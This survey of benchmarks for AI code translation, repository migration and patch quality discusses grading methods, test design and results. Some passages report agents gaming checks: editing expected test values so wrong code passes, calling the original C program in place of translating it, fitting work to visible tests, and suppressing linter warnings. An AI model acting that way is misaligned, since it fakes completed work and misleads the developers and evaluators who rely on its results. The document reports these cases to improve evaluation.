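Some benchmarks test translation of code smaller than a whole repository. In *RustRepoTrans* (2025), the model is given functions that depend on other code in a project and translates them into Rust. Zhang and colleagues report that models' performance fell by 41.5% to 56.2% when they had to handle these dependencies.

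*RepoTransAgent* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses hundreds of matching functions from six open-source projects that exist in both Java and C#. The system translates one function at a time into a project that is otherwise complete and already has tests. Its translations compiled for 55.34% of the functions and passed the tests for 45.84%. Contamination is a risk because the human translations are public.

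### Why the tests need translating too

Tests for a whole repository usually call the project's own functions, so a Python test such as `assert half(-7) == -4` cannot check Java code directly. Anthropic writes in its guide to large code migrations that tests in the original language often depend on internal functions that the new program won't have. A team therefore needs a way to apply the same checks to both programs.

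One solution is to translate the tests too, but this introduces new errors. A Java function must belong to a class, so the Java test has to name that class and will fail a correct translation that uses a different name. The translator may also drop or weaken an assertion. If one model translates both the function and the test, it might write `n / 2`, see the test fail, and change the expected result to −3 so that the incorrect function passes. Ibrahimzada and colleagues warn that an agent with both jobs may change the test instead of fixing the code, and they use a separate agent for the final check.

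A failed test may also reveal little about which code is wrong. Ibrahimzada and colleagues cite AlphaTrans, an earlier system for translating Java into Python. The average test in its projects calls three functions directly but runs 27, and a fault in any of the 27 can make the test fail.

Some pairs of languages can run together in one program, which lets the original tests call the translated code. Ibrahimzada and colleagues cite a study that measured 2.4% false positives and 7.6% false negatives with this method. Many language pairs can't be combined this way. *MatchFixAgent* describes a system that uses language models to judge whether two pieces of code are equivalent. Its verdicts matched those of earlier validation methods on 72.8% of translation pairs. When two methods disagree about a pair, one of them is wrong, so someone still has to examine a sample of the disagreements.

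### Fixing the tests or the structure in advance

*RepoTransBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that began in 2024 with 100 Python projects to be translated into Java. GPT-4o translated the tests, and people then compared them with the originals and corrected them, following fixed conventions. For example, a Python name such as `read_file` becomes `readFile` in Java, and a function with an optional argument becomes two Java functions with the same name.

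The model received the Python project and the finished Java tests, which contained the names it had to use. It had to write the rest of the Java project, including the file that lists the required libraries and the Java version. Mistakes in that file were a common cause of failure. Some projects also failed to compile because the code contained an emoji and the settings allowed only basic English characters.

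The builders checked the tests mainly by compiling them with a trial translation, which succeeded for 83 of the 100 projects. For the other 17, three people inspected the tests and agreed that they had not caused the compilation failures. Compiling is a weaker check than running the tests against a gold patch, because it doesn't show that a correct translation would pass.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the first attempt, passing all tests for 7.33% of the projects. Its code compiled for 28.33%. The models then had five rounds of debugging, in which they were given the error messages and revised their code. GPT-4o did best after debugging, rising from 4% to 21%. The error messages came from the same tests used for scoring, so the 21% measures how well a model can pass tests when it is given feedback from them.

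Zhang and colleagues built TransRepo-bench, a set of 13 small Java projects for translation into C#. The model receives a skeleton of the C# project with every file, class and function heading, but each function body is a stub, such as `return 0;`. GPT-4o produced the first version of the skeletons, but most did not compile, and people spent between 25 minutes and four and a half hours repairing each one.

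The skeleton also allows partial credit. For each test, the grader copies only the translated functions that the test needs into the skeleton, so a compilation error elsewhere doesn't affect the result. A translation can therefore earn a good score even if the complete project doesn't compile. When the researchers instead compiled GPT-4o's translations as whole projects, 11 of the 13 scored zero.

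With the skeleton, GPT-4o passed about 18% of the tests. Without it, GPT-4o passed 3.3%, mostly because the tests could not find the functions they needed to call. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the skeleton helped GPT-4o translate the logic. Requiring fixed names can also penalise good style. One translation failed because it used `GameStatus.Stopped`, the usual C# style, when the project apparently expected Java's `STOPPED`.

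Translating C to Rust requires harder decisions about structure. C programs often pass raw memory addresses, while Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about which part of a program may read or change a piece of data. For *CRUST-Bench*, Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote the Rust data types and function headings by hand for 100 C projects and adapted the C tests to match. In one project, a C function searches for a key through a raw address, and the Rust heading replaces the address with a list of bytes that carries its own length. The handwritten types and headings remove much of the design work from the task and rule out tools that merely copy C's unsafe patterns into Rust.

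Each project took about an hour and a half to prepare. Khatry and colleagues also wrote complete Rust versions of 20 projects and confirmed that these passed the tests, which is close to a gold-patch check for a fifth of the benchmark. But in the 25 projects where they measured coverage, the original tests covered an average of only 67% of the C code.

The best model, OpenAI's o1, passed all the tests for 15 of the 100 projects at the first attempt. The researchers then gave it three rounds of feedback:

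| Feedback to o1 | Projects that compile | Projects that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 15 |
| Compiler errors | 69 | 28 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests | 54 | 37 |

Showing the model its failed tests raised the number of correct projects but lowered the number that compiled. Khatry and colleagues suggest that the model responded to the tests with bolder changes that broke some of Rust's rules.

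### Testing behaviour from outside

A benchmark builder can avoid translating tests by comparing the original program's behavior with the translation's. *f2x50* (Surana and Srinivasan, 2026) presents a benchmark of 50 projects to translate into any language from Fortran, an old language that many scientific programs still use. The benchmark has 561 probes, each a single run with a fixed input and a rule for comparing the results.

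Several probes come from a project called roots-fortran, which finds where a function equals zero. In one of them, the routine has to solve x² − 2 = 0 by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains the solution. The steps are:

1. Compile the original Fortran file with a short program that supplies the input and prints the result.
2. Run the corresponding function in the translation on the same input.
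3. Compare the two results, allowing a difference of about 10⁻¹⁰.

Some difference is unavoidable because computers round decimal numbers. Three other solution methods have a looser limit of 10⁻⁶ because each may stop at a slightly different point.

The tester has to write an adapter, a small program that connects each probe to the right function in the new code. The translator can then choose any names and structure, but the tester must decide which functions correspond before seeing any results. Surana and Srinivasan also left out projects with a known public translation into Python, so that a model could not look up the answer.

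The main weakness is that the probes cover little of the code. The projects contain 6.57 million lines, but the 446 probes that run original source files exercise only 131 routines. Someone could pass all 446 by translating only those routines and the code they depend on. The other 115 probes are weaker evidence, and 73 of them compare the translation with a re-creation of the Fortran routine instead of the original.

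To check the scoring, Surana and Srinivasan ran Python translations from an earlier study through the benchmark. Of the 561 probes, 436 agreed, 74 gave different results and 51 could not run. Agreement was 77.7% of all probes, or 85.5% of those that ran. They recommend calculating agreement over all probes, which makes sense because the translation methods in the earlier study differed mainly in how many routines could run.

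The grader doesn't need an adapter for programs with a command line. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), the main tasks are 30 open-source programs written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++. The model rewrites each program in the other four languages, and the grader runs the result with roughly 100 to 400 hidden sets of commands and inputs. The model can reorganise the code completely, but it gets less help because no skeleton or visible test shows how to divide up the program. The method doesn't suit libraries, which other programs call directly.

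| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical size of a project | Fixed in advance | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoTransBench, 2024 version | 100, Python to Java | 352 lines | Java tests, visible to the model | All other code, project settings |
| TransRepo-bench | 13, Java to C# | 351 to 1,605 lines | Files, classes, function headings, settings, tests | Function bodies |
| CRUST-Bench | 100, C to Rust | 958 lines | Data types, function headings, visible tests | Function bodies, following Rust's rules |
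| f2x50 | 50, Fortran to any language | 20,180 lines (median) | Inputs and comparison rules | Structure, names and code |
| Code Migration | 120, among five languages | not stated | Behaviour at the command line | Structure, names and code |

### Results from 2026

The revised RepoTransBench, published in February 2026, has 1,897 tasks in 13 language pairs. The best method solved 32.8% of them. Success rates depended heavily on the direction of translation. They were below 10% from dynamic languages such as Python, where the programmer needn't declare the type of value each name holds, into static languages such as Java, where the compiler checks declared types. In the opposite direction, they were between 45% and 63%. A model translating Python into Java has to infer types that are missing from the Python code, and one mistake can stop the whole project from compiling.

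Vals AI found almost no such difference between target languages. The average pass rate across 79 models was 22.9% for translations into Python and 23.1% for translations into Java. Most of the programs translated into Java were written in other static languages, so the original code usually includes the types already. The models also work as agents, so they can respond to compiler errors while translating.

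Ibrahimzada and colleagues built ReCodeAgent and tested it on 118 projects. Its translations passed an average of 86.5% of the tests per project, about 61 percentage points more than those of the earlier systems they compared it with. The projects average 1,975 lines and cover four language pairs: C to Rust, Go to Rust, Java to Python, and Python to JavaScript. A translation took 57 minutes and cost $15.30 on average.

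ReCodeAgent's 86.5% can't be compared directly with o1's 37% on CRUST-Bench, because the CRUST-Bench figure counts only projects that pass every test. A system that passed nine out of ten tests in every project would average 90% by ReCodeAgent's measure but score zero by CRUST-Bench's.

The two measures differ just as much in Code Migration. On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with an average of 69.83% of hidden tests passed, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (68.17%) and GPT-6 Astra (67.74%). These averages include ten COBOL programs, which make up a quarter of the score. Vals AI also analysed the other 120 tasks, though its analysis may predate the newest entries. In that analysis, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 tasks but didn't pass all the tests on any task. Only Claude Fable 5 passed every test on any task, and it did so on six. Vals AI has since revised the tests in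 a new version, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

Results also depend on the size of the project. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ben-Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on translating 21 projects, using hidden tests that ran each translated program through the command line or web requests. Pass rates were above 90% for projects of under 10,000 lines and below 20% for those of over 50,000. Each size group is small, and the large projects may be harder for reasons other than length. Even so, the average projects in RepoTransBench's first version and in CRUST-Bench have fewer than 1,000 lines, so a high score on either would be weak evidence about a system 50 times as large.

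## Migrating whole systems and checking more than output

A migration moves a working program to new technology, such as another language or build tool, and should leave its behaviour unchanged. A bug-fixing task has at least one fail-to-pass test, but a migration starts from code that already passes every behavioural test. An agent that returns the original code unchanged therefore passes them all. More behavioural tests wouldn't catch this, because their expected outputs come from the original program.

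Wrapping the old program in a little new code works just as well. If the task were to translate the Python function `half` into Java, a Java program that only ran the Python version and printed its result would print the right answer for every input, which the literal translation does not.

Agents sometimes take this shortcut. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to translate an interpreter of about 23,000 lines (an interpreter is a program that runs other programs). In one experiment, the agent called the original C program instead of translating it.

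### A benchmark with three stages

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also checks that the old technology is gone. It has 20 migrations of open-source projects, which range from 803 to 358,006 lines and include the database SQLite and the compression library zlib. An agent gets the source code and the tools for both the old and the new technology, and has between 6 and 30 hours to work. It has no internet access, and the project's history contains only one commit, so the agent can't find an earlier migration in it.

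The grader then applies three stages:

1. **Migration audit.** A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers 5 to 10 questions about the task, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority counts. One failed question gives the run a score of zero.
2. **Behavioural tests.** The benchmark has 130,118 checks, whose expected results come from running the original programs. The migrated program must pass every check for its task.
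3. **Search for differences.** Six coding agents get both versions and an hour each to find something that the original does and the migration doesn't. Five have an assigned area and the sixth can look anywhere. A difference counts only if the agent supplies a test that passes on the original and fails on the migration, and the result must repeat three times.

If s is the number of searchers that find no difference, a run that passes the first two stages scores

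0.4 + 0.6 × s / 6

A migration that passes all the checks scores 0.4 if all six searchers break it, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 3/6 = 0.7 if only three do.

### Where 520 runs ended

Hong and colleagues tested eight models at various effort settings, 26 combinations in all, with one attempt at each of 20 tasks. Of the 520 runs, 340 passed the audit, and 88 of those passed every behavioural check. The searchers found differences in 60 of the 88, so 28 runs (5.4% of the 520) passed all three stages. On 13 of the tasks, no run passed all three.

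Another 30 runs passed every behavioural check but failed the audit. A benchmark that used only the behavioural tests would have counted 118 successes, more than four times as many as the full procedure did.

Some of the differences the searchers found were very small. ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, accepts uploads in two formats and reads a label in each request to tell which one it has received. The original cuts this label at the first space or semicolon, but one migrated version cut it only at a semicolon, so a request with an extra space in the label went to the wrong part of the program. Cutting at a space came from the old framework, and the people who wrote the fixed checks hadn't known about it.

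Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 47.0 out of 100, at its second-highest effort setting. Five of its 20 runs passed all three stages and six more earned partial credit, at an average cost of about $75 per task. At its highest effort setting, it scored 31.0. The next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 28.5. With only one attempt at each of 20 tasks, the margin of error on the 47.0 is roughly 20 points either way, so the order of the effort settings may be due to chance.

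Scores also varied with the kind of migration:

| What changes | Tasks | Runs that pass the audit | Of those, pass every check | Of those, survive all six searchers | Runs that pass all three stages | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools, e.g. Maven to Gradle | 3 | 80.8% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 7.7% | 31.4 |
| Platform, e.g. an ordinary operating system to WebAssembly | 3 | 57.7% | 37.8% | 23.5% | 5.1% | 17.2 |
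| Framework, e.g. Vue to React | 7 | 72.5% | 18.9% | 56.0% | 7.7% | 12.0 |
| Language, e.g. C to Rust | 7 | 54.9% | 12.0% | 33.3% | 2.2% | 5.6 |

Changing build tools leaves most of the program's own code unchanged, so it is less likely to break the recorded behaviour. A language rewrite replaces all of that code, and only 12 of 182 such runs reached the searchers.

The mean scores exaggerate some of these contrasts. Build-tool and framework migrations passed all three stages equally often, in 7.7% of runs. The build-tool score is much higher because a much larger share of runs earned the 0.4 for reaching the last stage. The groups are also small enough for a single task to strongly affect the results. All six fully successful build-tool runs came from PyCryptodome, a cryptography library, and nine of the 14 successful framework runs came from the 803-line project, a server for uploading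 files.

### Checking the judge and the searchers

The audit depends on a language model's judgement, so Hong and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of two software-engineering researchers who had not worked on the benchmark. Each researcher reviewed all the runs of three tasks, using the same questions as the model. They agreed with the model on 140 of 156 runs. The model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements, but 12 of those 14 runs also failed a behavioural check. Its strictness therefore changed the outcome of at most two runs.

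The three answers to each question also agreed 96.3% of the time. But one failed question is enough to reject a run, and 35 of the 340 runs that passed the audit had passed at least one question by a two-to-one vote.

Deciding what counts as a migration is harder. One task is to rewrite cmark, which converts a simple text format called Markdown, from C to Rust. Five runs passed all 4,184 checks and failed only the audit question about whether the Rust code is the real implementation. In one of them, by Claude Opus 5, no C remained in the build. The auditing model rejected it because the Rust copied C's data layout and manual memory handling piece by piece, and so gained none of Rust's safety. The audit here therefore also judges the quality of the new code. The researcher who reviewed this task agreed with the auditing model on 25 of the 26 runs. Still, Hong and colleagues describe all 30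 runs of this kind as having skipped the migration, which is too strong for a program that an agent did rewrite in Rust.

The results of the last stage depend on which models do the searching. The two searchers that used Claude Opus 5 found differences in 55.7% and 53.4% of the migrations, while the other four found them in 21.6% to 26.1%. Without the two Opus searchers, 46 runs would have passed instead of 28. The same migration could get a lower score if a future version uses stronger searchers, so a fair comparison over time requires the same six searchers.

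Claude Opus 5 also leads the ranking, probably because its migrations were harder to break and not because the Opus searchers favoured them. The Opus searchers broke 40.8% of Opus's migrations and 65.0% of the others. The non-Opus searchers broke fewer of both, 17.1% and 29.1%, but the ratio was about the same.

The benchmark has no reference solutions. Hong and colleagues confirmed that each original program passes its own checks, which would expose many faulty tests, but they did not confirm that a migrated program could pass them. For each of the 13 tasks that no run completed, it is not yet clear whether the task is very hard or its checks require something the new technology can't reproduce.

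### Is it fair to give no credit below 100%?

Hong and colleagues argue that a replacement with even one fault can harm the people who rely on the program. In one of their examples, four models moved a website from Vue to React and passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks, but the new home page's address ended in `/` instead of `/#/`. They say this would break every bookmark and shared link. In another, five models passed 380 of 381 checks for PyCryptodome but left the package's description empty, so its page in the public index of Python libraries would be blank.

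Both are real faults, but a maintainer could probably fill in a missing description in minutes. That run gets the same score as one that fails thousands of checks. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the behavioural checks and 26% passed them all. A team that expects to finish the work by hand would want to know about the runs in between.

The rule can also make a task harder just because the task has more checks. Suppose each check has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. A migration would then pass every check 99% of the time on the task with the fewest checks (113), but only 11% of the time on the task with the most (21,769). Real failures tend to cluster, which weakens the effect, and the task with 113 checks was among those that no run completed.

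The strict rule makes sense for judging whether the new program can replace the old one without further work. The share of checks passed is also useful for measuring progress, if it covers only runs that pass the audit. Hong and colleagues, however, average it over all runs, including those that kept the old code. By that measure, Kimi K3 (93.9%) is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 at its best setting (92.8%), though its score under the strict rule is less than half as high.

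### TRACTOR and the meaning of a C program

Rust's strict memory rules prevent many of the security holes found in C programs. TRACTOR, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, therefore aims to automate the translation of old C code into Rust. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the translated code should match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work.

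MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translators. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of small C programs, each with tens of cases, and three larger projects, all released by September 2026. The first set mostly contains code that is easy to express in Rust. The second adds harder features, such as memory that a program requests while running and must later release, and includes a few entries from a contest for C programs whose real behaviour is deliberately hard to see. The largest project has around 100,000 lines and is a modified version of libgit2, a library for handling the history of code. Research teams receive some cases six months before an evaluation, and the laboratory keeps others hidden.

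Each test is a test vector, which records one run of the program. For a C program that halves a number, a vector might give −7 as the input and expect an output of −3, no error message, and a return code of 0, which signals success. A longer form also runs a set-up script first and compares the files that the program creates, changes or deletes.

The benchmark separates libraries from executables, which a person or script runs as a command. A translator can completely reorganise an executable as long as it behaves the same from outside, but a translated library must keep the name and signature of every function that existing C programs call. This requirement lets a team replace a large C system one library at a time, but it restricts the design of the Rust code.

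Some C operations, such as reading past the end of an array, have no defined meaning. The compiler may do anything with them, so the language gives no correct answer for a translation to match. Okhravi and colleagues instead use the compiled program as the standard. Suppose a program reads the fifth item of a four-item array and always prints 7 when compiled with the laboratory's compiler. Under their rule, the Rust version should also print 7. A version that stopped with an error message would be safer but would count as wrong.

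This rule conflicts with a main reason for moving to Rust, to remove such errors. For now, Okhravi and colleagues leave known cases out of the automatic score and assess them separately. They don't settle whether the translated program should preserve the old behaviour or stop with an error, but they consider a silent change the most dangerous outcome.

### Why counting "unsafe" can mislead

Rust's `unsafe` keyword marks code that does things the compiler can't check, such as following a raw memory address. Many studies measure safety by counting its uses. This count can be misleading because one `unsafe` block can contain a single risky operation or hundreds. Okhravi and colleagues modified the Rust compiler to count the operations themselves.

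Even an exact count of unsafe operations doesn't show whether they were necessary. A Rust library that C programs can call needs some `unsafe` code at the interface between the two languages. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* notes that such code may still be sound. Ranking libraries and executables together is therefore unfair.

Counting safe functions can also mislead, because the code that runs may not call them. In one translation that Okhravi and colleagues examined, a team had written a safe version of a function and an `unsafe` wrapper for C programs to call. The wrapper should have called the safe function, but instead it contained a complete second copy of the logic.

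Percentages also depend on how a translator divides up the code. Le-Anh, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* that 98.47% of the files their tool RustPrint produced with GPT-5.4 contained no `unsafe` blocks. A project with all its `unsafe` code in one of ten files scores 90% on this measure. Splitting the nine safe files into 99 raises the score to 99% without making the program any safer.

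A program with no `unsafe` code can still have security problems. Wang and colleagues put 20 known vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, and translated it into Rust without `unsafe`. By their own review, the translation eliminated 14. Four no longer corrupted memory but could still make the program fail in another way. The other two remained, and both let an attacker crash the program with nested function calls that used up its stack space. Running known attacks against the translation is slower than counting `unsafe` keywords, but it tests the security benefit directly.

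### Measuring style and speed

Code that behaves correctly may still be hard to maintain. Okhravi and colleagues give the example of a C program that prints "Hello World". A Rust programmer would write it in three lines, but C2Rust, a rule-based translator, produces 11 lines that call C's printing function and use `unsafe`.

To measure style, the laboratory counts compiler warnings and suggestions from Clippy, a program that checks Rust code for poor habits. Human reviewers also rate the code from 1 to 5 in six areas, including error handling and documentation. These ratings matter because a translator can lower the Clippy count by adding lines that turn off its warnings for a whole project.

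Clippy can also miss bad code without any such trick. Dehghan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, found that C2Rust's translations received almost no performance warnings, so that measure alone would rank them above more idiomatic translations. Most of those warnings suggest improvements to code that is already close to normal Rust, so they don't apply to C2Rust's output.

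The laboratory measures running time, memory use and how many lines of C a translator handles per hour. It runs the tests in random order after some warm-up runs, so that data cached by the computer doesn't favour one translator. Lincoln Laboratory publishes the research teams' results on the programme's website, not in the benchmark report.

Other studies show that a translation can behave correctly and still run much more slowly than the original. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared C programs with C2Rust's translations of them. In the first eight projects, 12 of 19 operations were more than 3% slower, and the worst took 62.2% longer. A single speed figure for a project can hide a serious slowdown. In one project, a tool that computes short numeric codes for data, the running times of three operations changed by −0.3%, +33.1% and +62.2% on the same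 input.

One cause of the slowdowns is that Rust checks whether a position lies inside a list before using it. The compression program bzip2 fills a table of 256 entries at position `i * 16 + j`, where `i` and `j` are both below 16, so the position is always valid. The translated code still checked it every time because the compiler could no longer infer this from the translated control flow. Yuan and colleagues traced the slowdowns to nine such problems. C2Rust keeps much of C's unsafe memory handling, so the slowdowns aren't simply a result of making the program safer.

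The differences were larger in 12 further projects. One operation that reads web server responses took almost four times as long as in C, while a compression operation took 25.9% less time. Yuan and colleagues used their tool, PerfR, to speed up the translations. It made 40 of 41 operations faster than in C2Rust's version, and 18 of them faster than in C. OpenAI's Codex, given 30 minutes per project for the same job, changed the output of four operations. Optimising a translation can therefore change its behaviour, which is a reason to rerun the behavioural tests afterwards.

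### What translation costs, and who is grading

In a 2026 keynote at a security conference, Wallach (2026) called full rewrites of old C software in Rust too expensive at present. Recent tools have brought the model fees down a long way, but the published figures cover very different amounts of work:

| Tool | C code translated | Behaviour | Model fees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rustine (Dehghan and colleagues) | 23 programs of 27 to 13,200 lines | 87% of assertions pass, after a developer's repairs | $0.48 per program on average | 3.92 hours on average, plus repairs |
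| Reboot (Wang and colleagues) | Six interpreters of about 6,000 to 23,000 lines | All provided tests pass, and 62% to 92% of unseen ones | $460 to $1,780 per program | 28 to 90 hours |
| RustPrint (Le-Anh and colleagues) | Eight projects of 11,400 to 83,700 lines | 95% to 99% of translated tests pass, depending on the model | not compared here | not compared here |

Rustine's 48-cent cost excludes human repair, the most expensive part. Dehghan and colleagues report that ten of the 23 translations needed no repair, though two of those ten had no assertions to check. A developer spent up to ten hours on each of the other 13. Eleven of those eventually passed everything after an average of 4.5 hours, which would cost about $225 per program at $50 an hour.

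The 87% pass rate is also less informative than it looks. Two programs supply almost 99% of the 1.2 million assertions, and one, the image library lodepng, accounts for nearly all the failures. Without lodepng, the pass rate would be 99.95%. An average of the programs' pass rates would be easier to interpret because it wouldn't depend on how many assertions each program has.

Spending more on model fees can also improve quality. Dehghan and colleagues cite an earlier tool, Syzygy, which translated the compression program zopfli for about $800 and produced no `unsafe` code. Rustine translated the same program for $0.71 but left 14 `unsafe` constructs. The comparison isn't exact, because Rustine used cheaper models. Dehghan and colleagues estimate that Rustine would have cost $10.92 with the model that Syzygy used.

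Reboot's translation of mujs passed all 187 provided tests but only 163 of the 218 that Wang and colleagues had kept back, which shows how much a tool can fit its work to the tests it sees. Five of the six translated interpreters were slower than the C versions, with a typical test taking 28% to 51% longer. Those times include starting the program, which may hide part of the slowdown in short tests. One of the tool's developers had to step in between one and 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time, and someone new to the system might need longer.

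All of these researchers tested their own tools, and sometimes the measure favours the tool. RustPrint writes a description of the C program, then repairs the Rust version until its description matches. Le-Anh and colleagues score the result by having a language model compare the two descriptions. RustPrint reached 93.26% with one model, against 52.52% for Claude Code. Only RustPrint could work towards this measure, so a large gap is to be expected. The gap was smaller on translated tests, which are better evidence, with RustPrint at 95.17% and Claude Code at 79.85%.

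Yao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeC2Rust*, report that their tool translated eight projects with no `unsafe` lines, and that the translations passed all the original end-to-end tests. On five projects, it cost 66.1% less than SmartC2Rust. They warn that translated code can pass such tests without preserving the original algorithm, a milder form of the untouched-original problem.

Comparisons with a rival's tool also need caution. Wang and colleagues spent more than five days trying to run SmartC2Rust on their interpreters and could not get a complete translation of any of them. Its developers had tested it on programs of up to about 4,000 lines, and might have had more success than Wang's team with larger ones. TRACTOR reduces both problems, because Lincoln Laboratory doesn't compete with the teams it tests and can run every translator on the same computers and on cases the teams haven't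 seen.

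## From a score to a decision about use

A team considering a model for bug fixing needs to know how many of the model's patches would be good enough to merge. A resolve rate counts only the patches that pass the tests. In March 2026, METR measured the difference by asking maintainers to review patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks.

### What maintainers would merge

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human patches and 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

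The reviewers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the old code, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. For each one, they decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because the models had no instructions to write proper ones. This made the review easier to pass.

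The projects had merged all 47 human patches when they were new, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary, and divides by it:

adjusted merge rate = share of a model's patches that maintainers would merge / 0.68

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning they would merge its patches half as often as the human ones. A patch that fails the grader counts as rejected.

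On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the resolve rate, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment, though by these averages the share is closer to two in five.

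The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. The example model's adjusted rate would be 62% instead of 50% if the true figure were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are now part of their projects' code.

The gap appeared in all three projects, but it ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so that figure may partly reflect one reviewer's standards.

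Some rejected patches passed the tests but didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. The main change with Claude Opus 4 was that fewer patches failed the tests and more had poor code quality. Code quality then improved with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

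METR also found that the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the resolve rate, but it considers this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval includes zero. Without GPT-5, the difference falls to 4.1 points, and in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the resolve rate.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, and METR tested only one scaffold. METR therefore doesn't claim that these models couldn't write mergeable code, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

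### Stricter grading of newer models

Later benchmarks apply similar standards to models from 2026. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports two scores for each model, one for passing the tests and one for passing them and meeting code quality standards. Claude Opus 5 scored 62.1% on tests alone and 34.7% with quality included, so about 56% of its passing patches also met the quality standards. That is close to METR's adjusted figure for much older models. However, two language models judged the quality, rather than maintainers.

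The two scores also show different amounts of progress. On tests alone, Opus 5 scored 62.1%, about 18 points higher than Opus 4.8. With quality included, it scored 34.7%, 4.2 points higher than Opus 4.8. This fits METR's finding that merge rates rise more slowly, but the comparison covers only two models and 95 tasks.

For FrontierCode, maintainers wrote the criteria themselves. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare. The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks.

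One FrontierCode task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to replace all code that prints warnings directly. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical today, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. Another project might merge the patch and fix the lines afterwards, so a FrontierCode score depends partly on how strict its maintainers chose to be. Outsiders can't check those choices because Cognition, which built the benchmark and also sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private.

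The developers of Ruby on Rails (2026), a toolkit for building websites, run their own test of whether a model uses functions the project already has. Claude Fable 5.1 recalled the relevant function without prompting in 26 of 63 runs. In eight runs it wrote its own replacement, which may pass the checks but isn't how Rails programmers would do it.

### Acceptance in live projects

In live projects, agents can get feedback and run automated checks, and a person has often chosen the task. Several sources count how many of the agents' pull requests are merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers popular open-source projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only changes meant to make a program faster or less wasteful. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe,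 2026) covers files that configure servers and networks. Microsoft has published figures for `dotnet/runtime`, the repository at the core of its .NET programming platform. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding tools, gives a recent merge rate for GitHub's Copilot agent.

| Source | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 9,799 by five agents, all with human comments | 63.1% |
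| Qi and colleagues | 1,262 performance fixes by six agents | 57% of those closed |
| Barrak and colleagues | Infrastructure changes with undisclosed agent involvement | 87.4% |
| Microsoft | 878 by Copilot's agent, May 2025 to March 2026 | 67.9% of those closed |
| Amplifying | 115,560 by Copilot's agent, August to October 2026 | 68.2% |

These rates are hard to compare with each other or with human rates. Barrak and colleagues found that pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement had a higher overall merge rate than human ones (87.4% against 78.9%). This is because agents did more of their work in repositories that merge most pull requests. Within the same repository, their merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than the human rate. When the agent's involvement was disclosed, the shortfall was 8.4 points, even for the same kind of change.

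The merge rate also depends on which agents a study includes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counts 1,497 rejections among 3,225 bug fixes, so projects merged at most 54%. This figure doesn't show that agents are worse at bug fixing than at other work, because the paper leaves out OpenAI's Codex, which had a high merge rate in the sample that Peralta and colleagues used. Without Codex, their merge rate also falls, from 63.1% to 57.6%.

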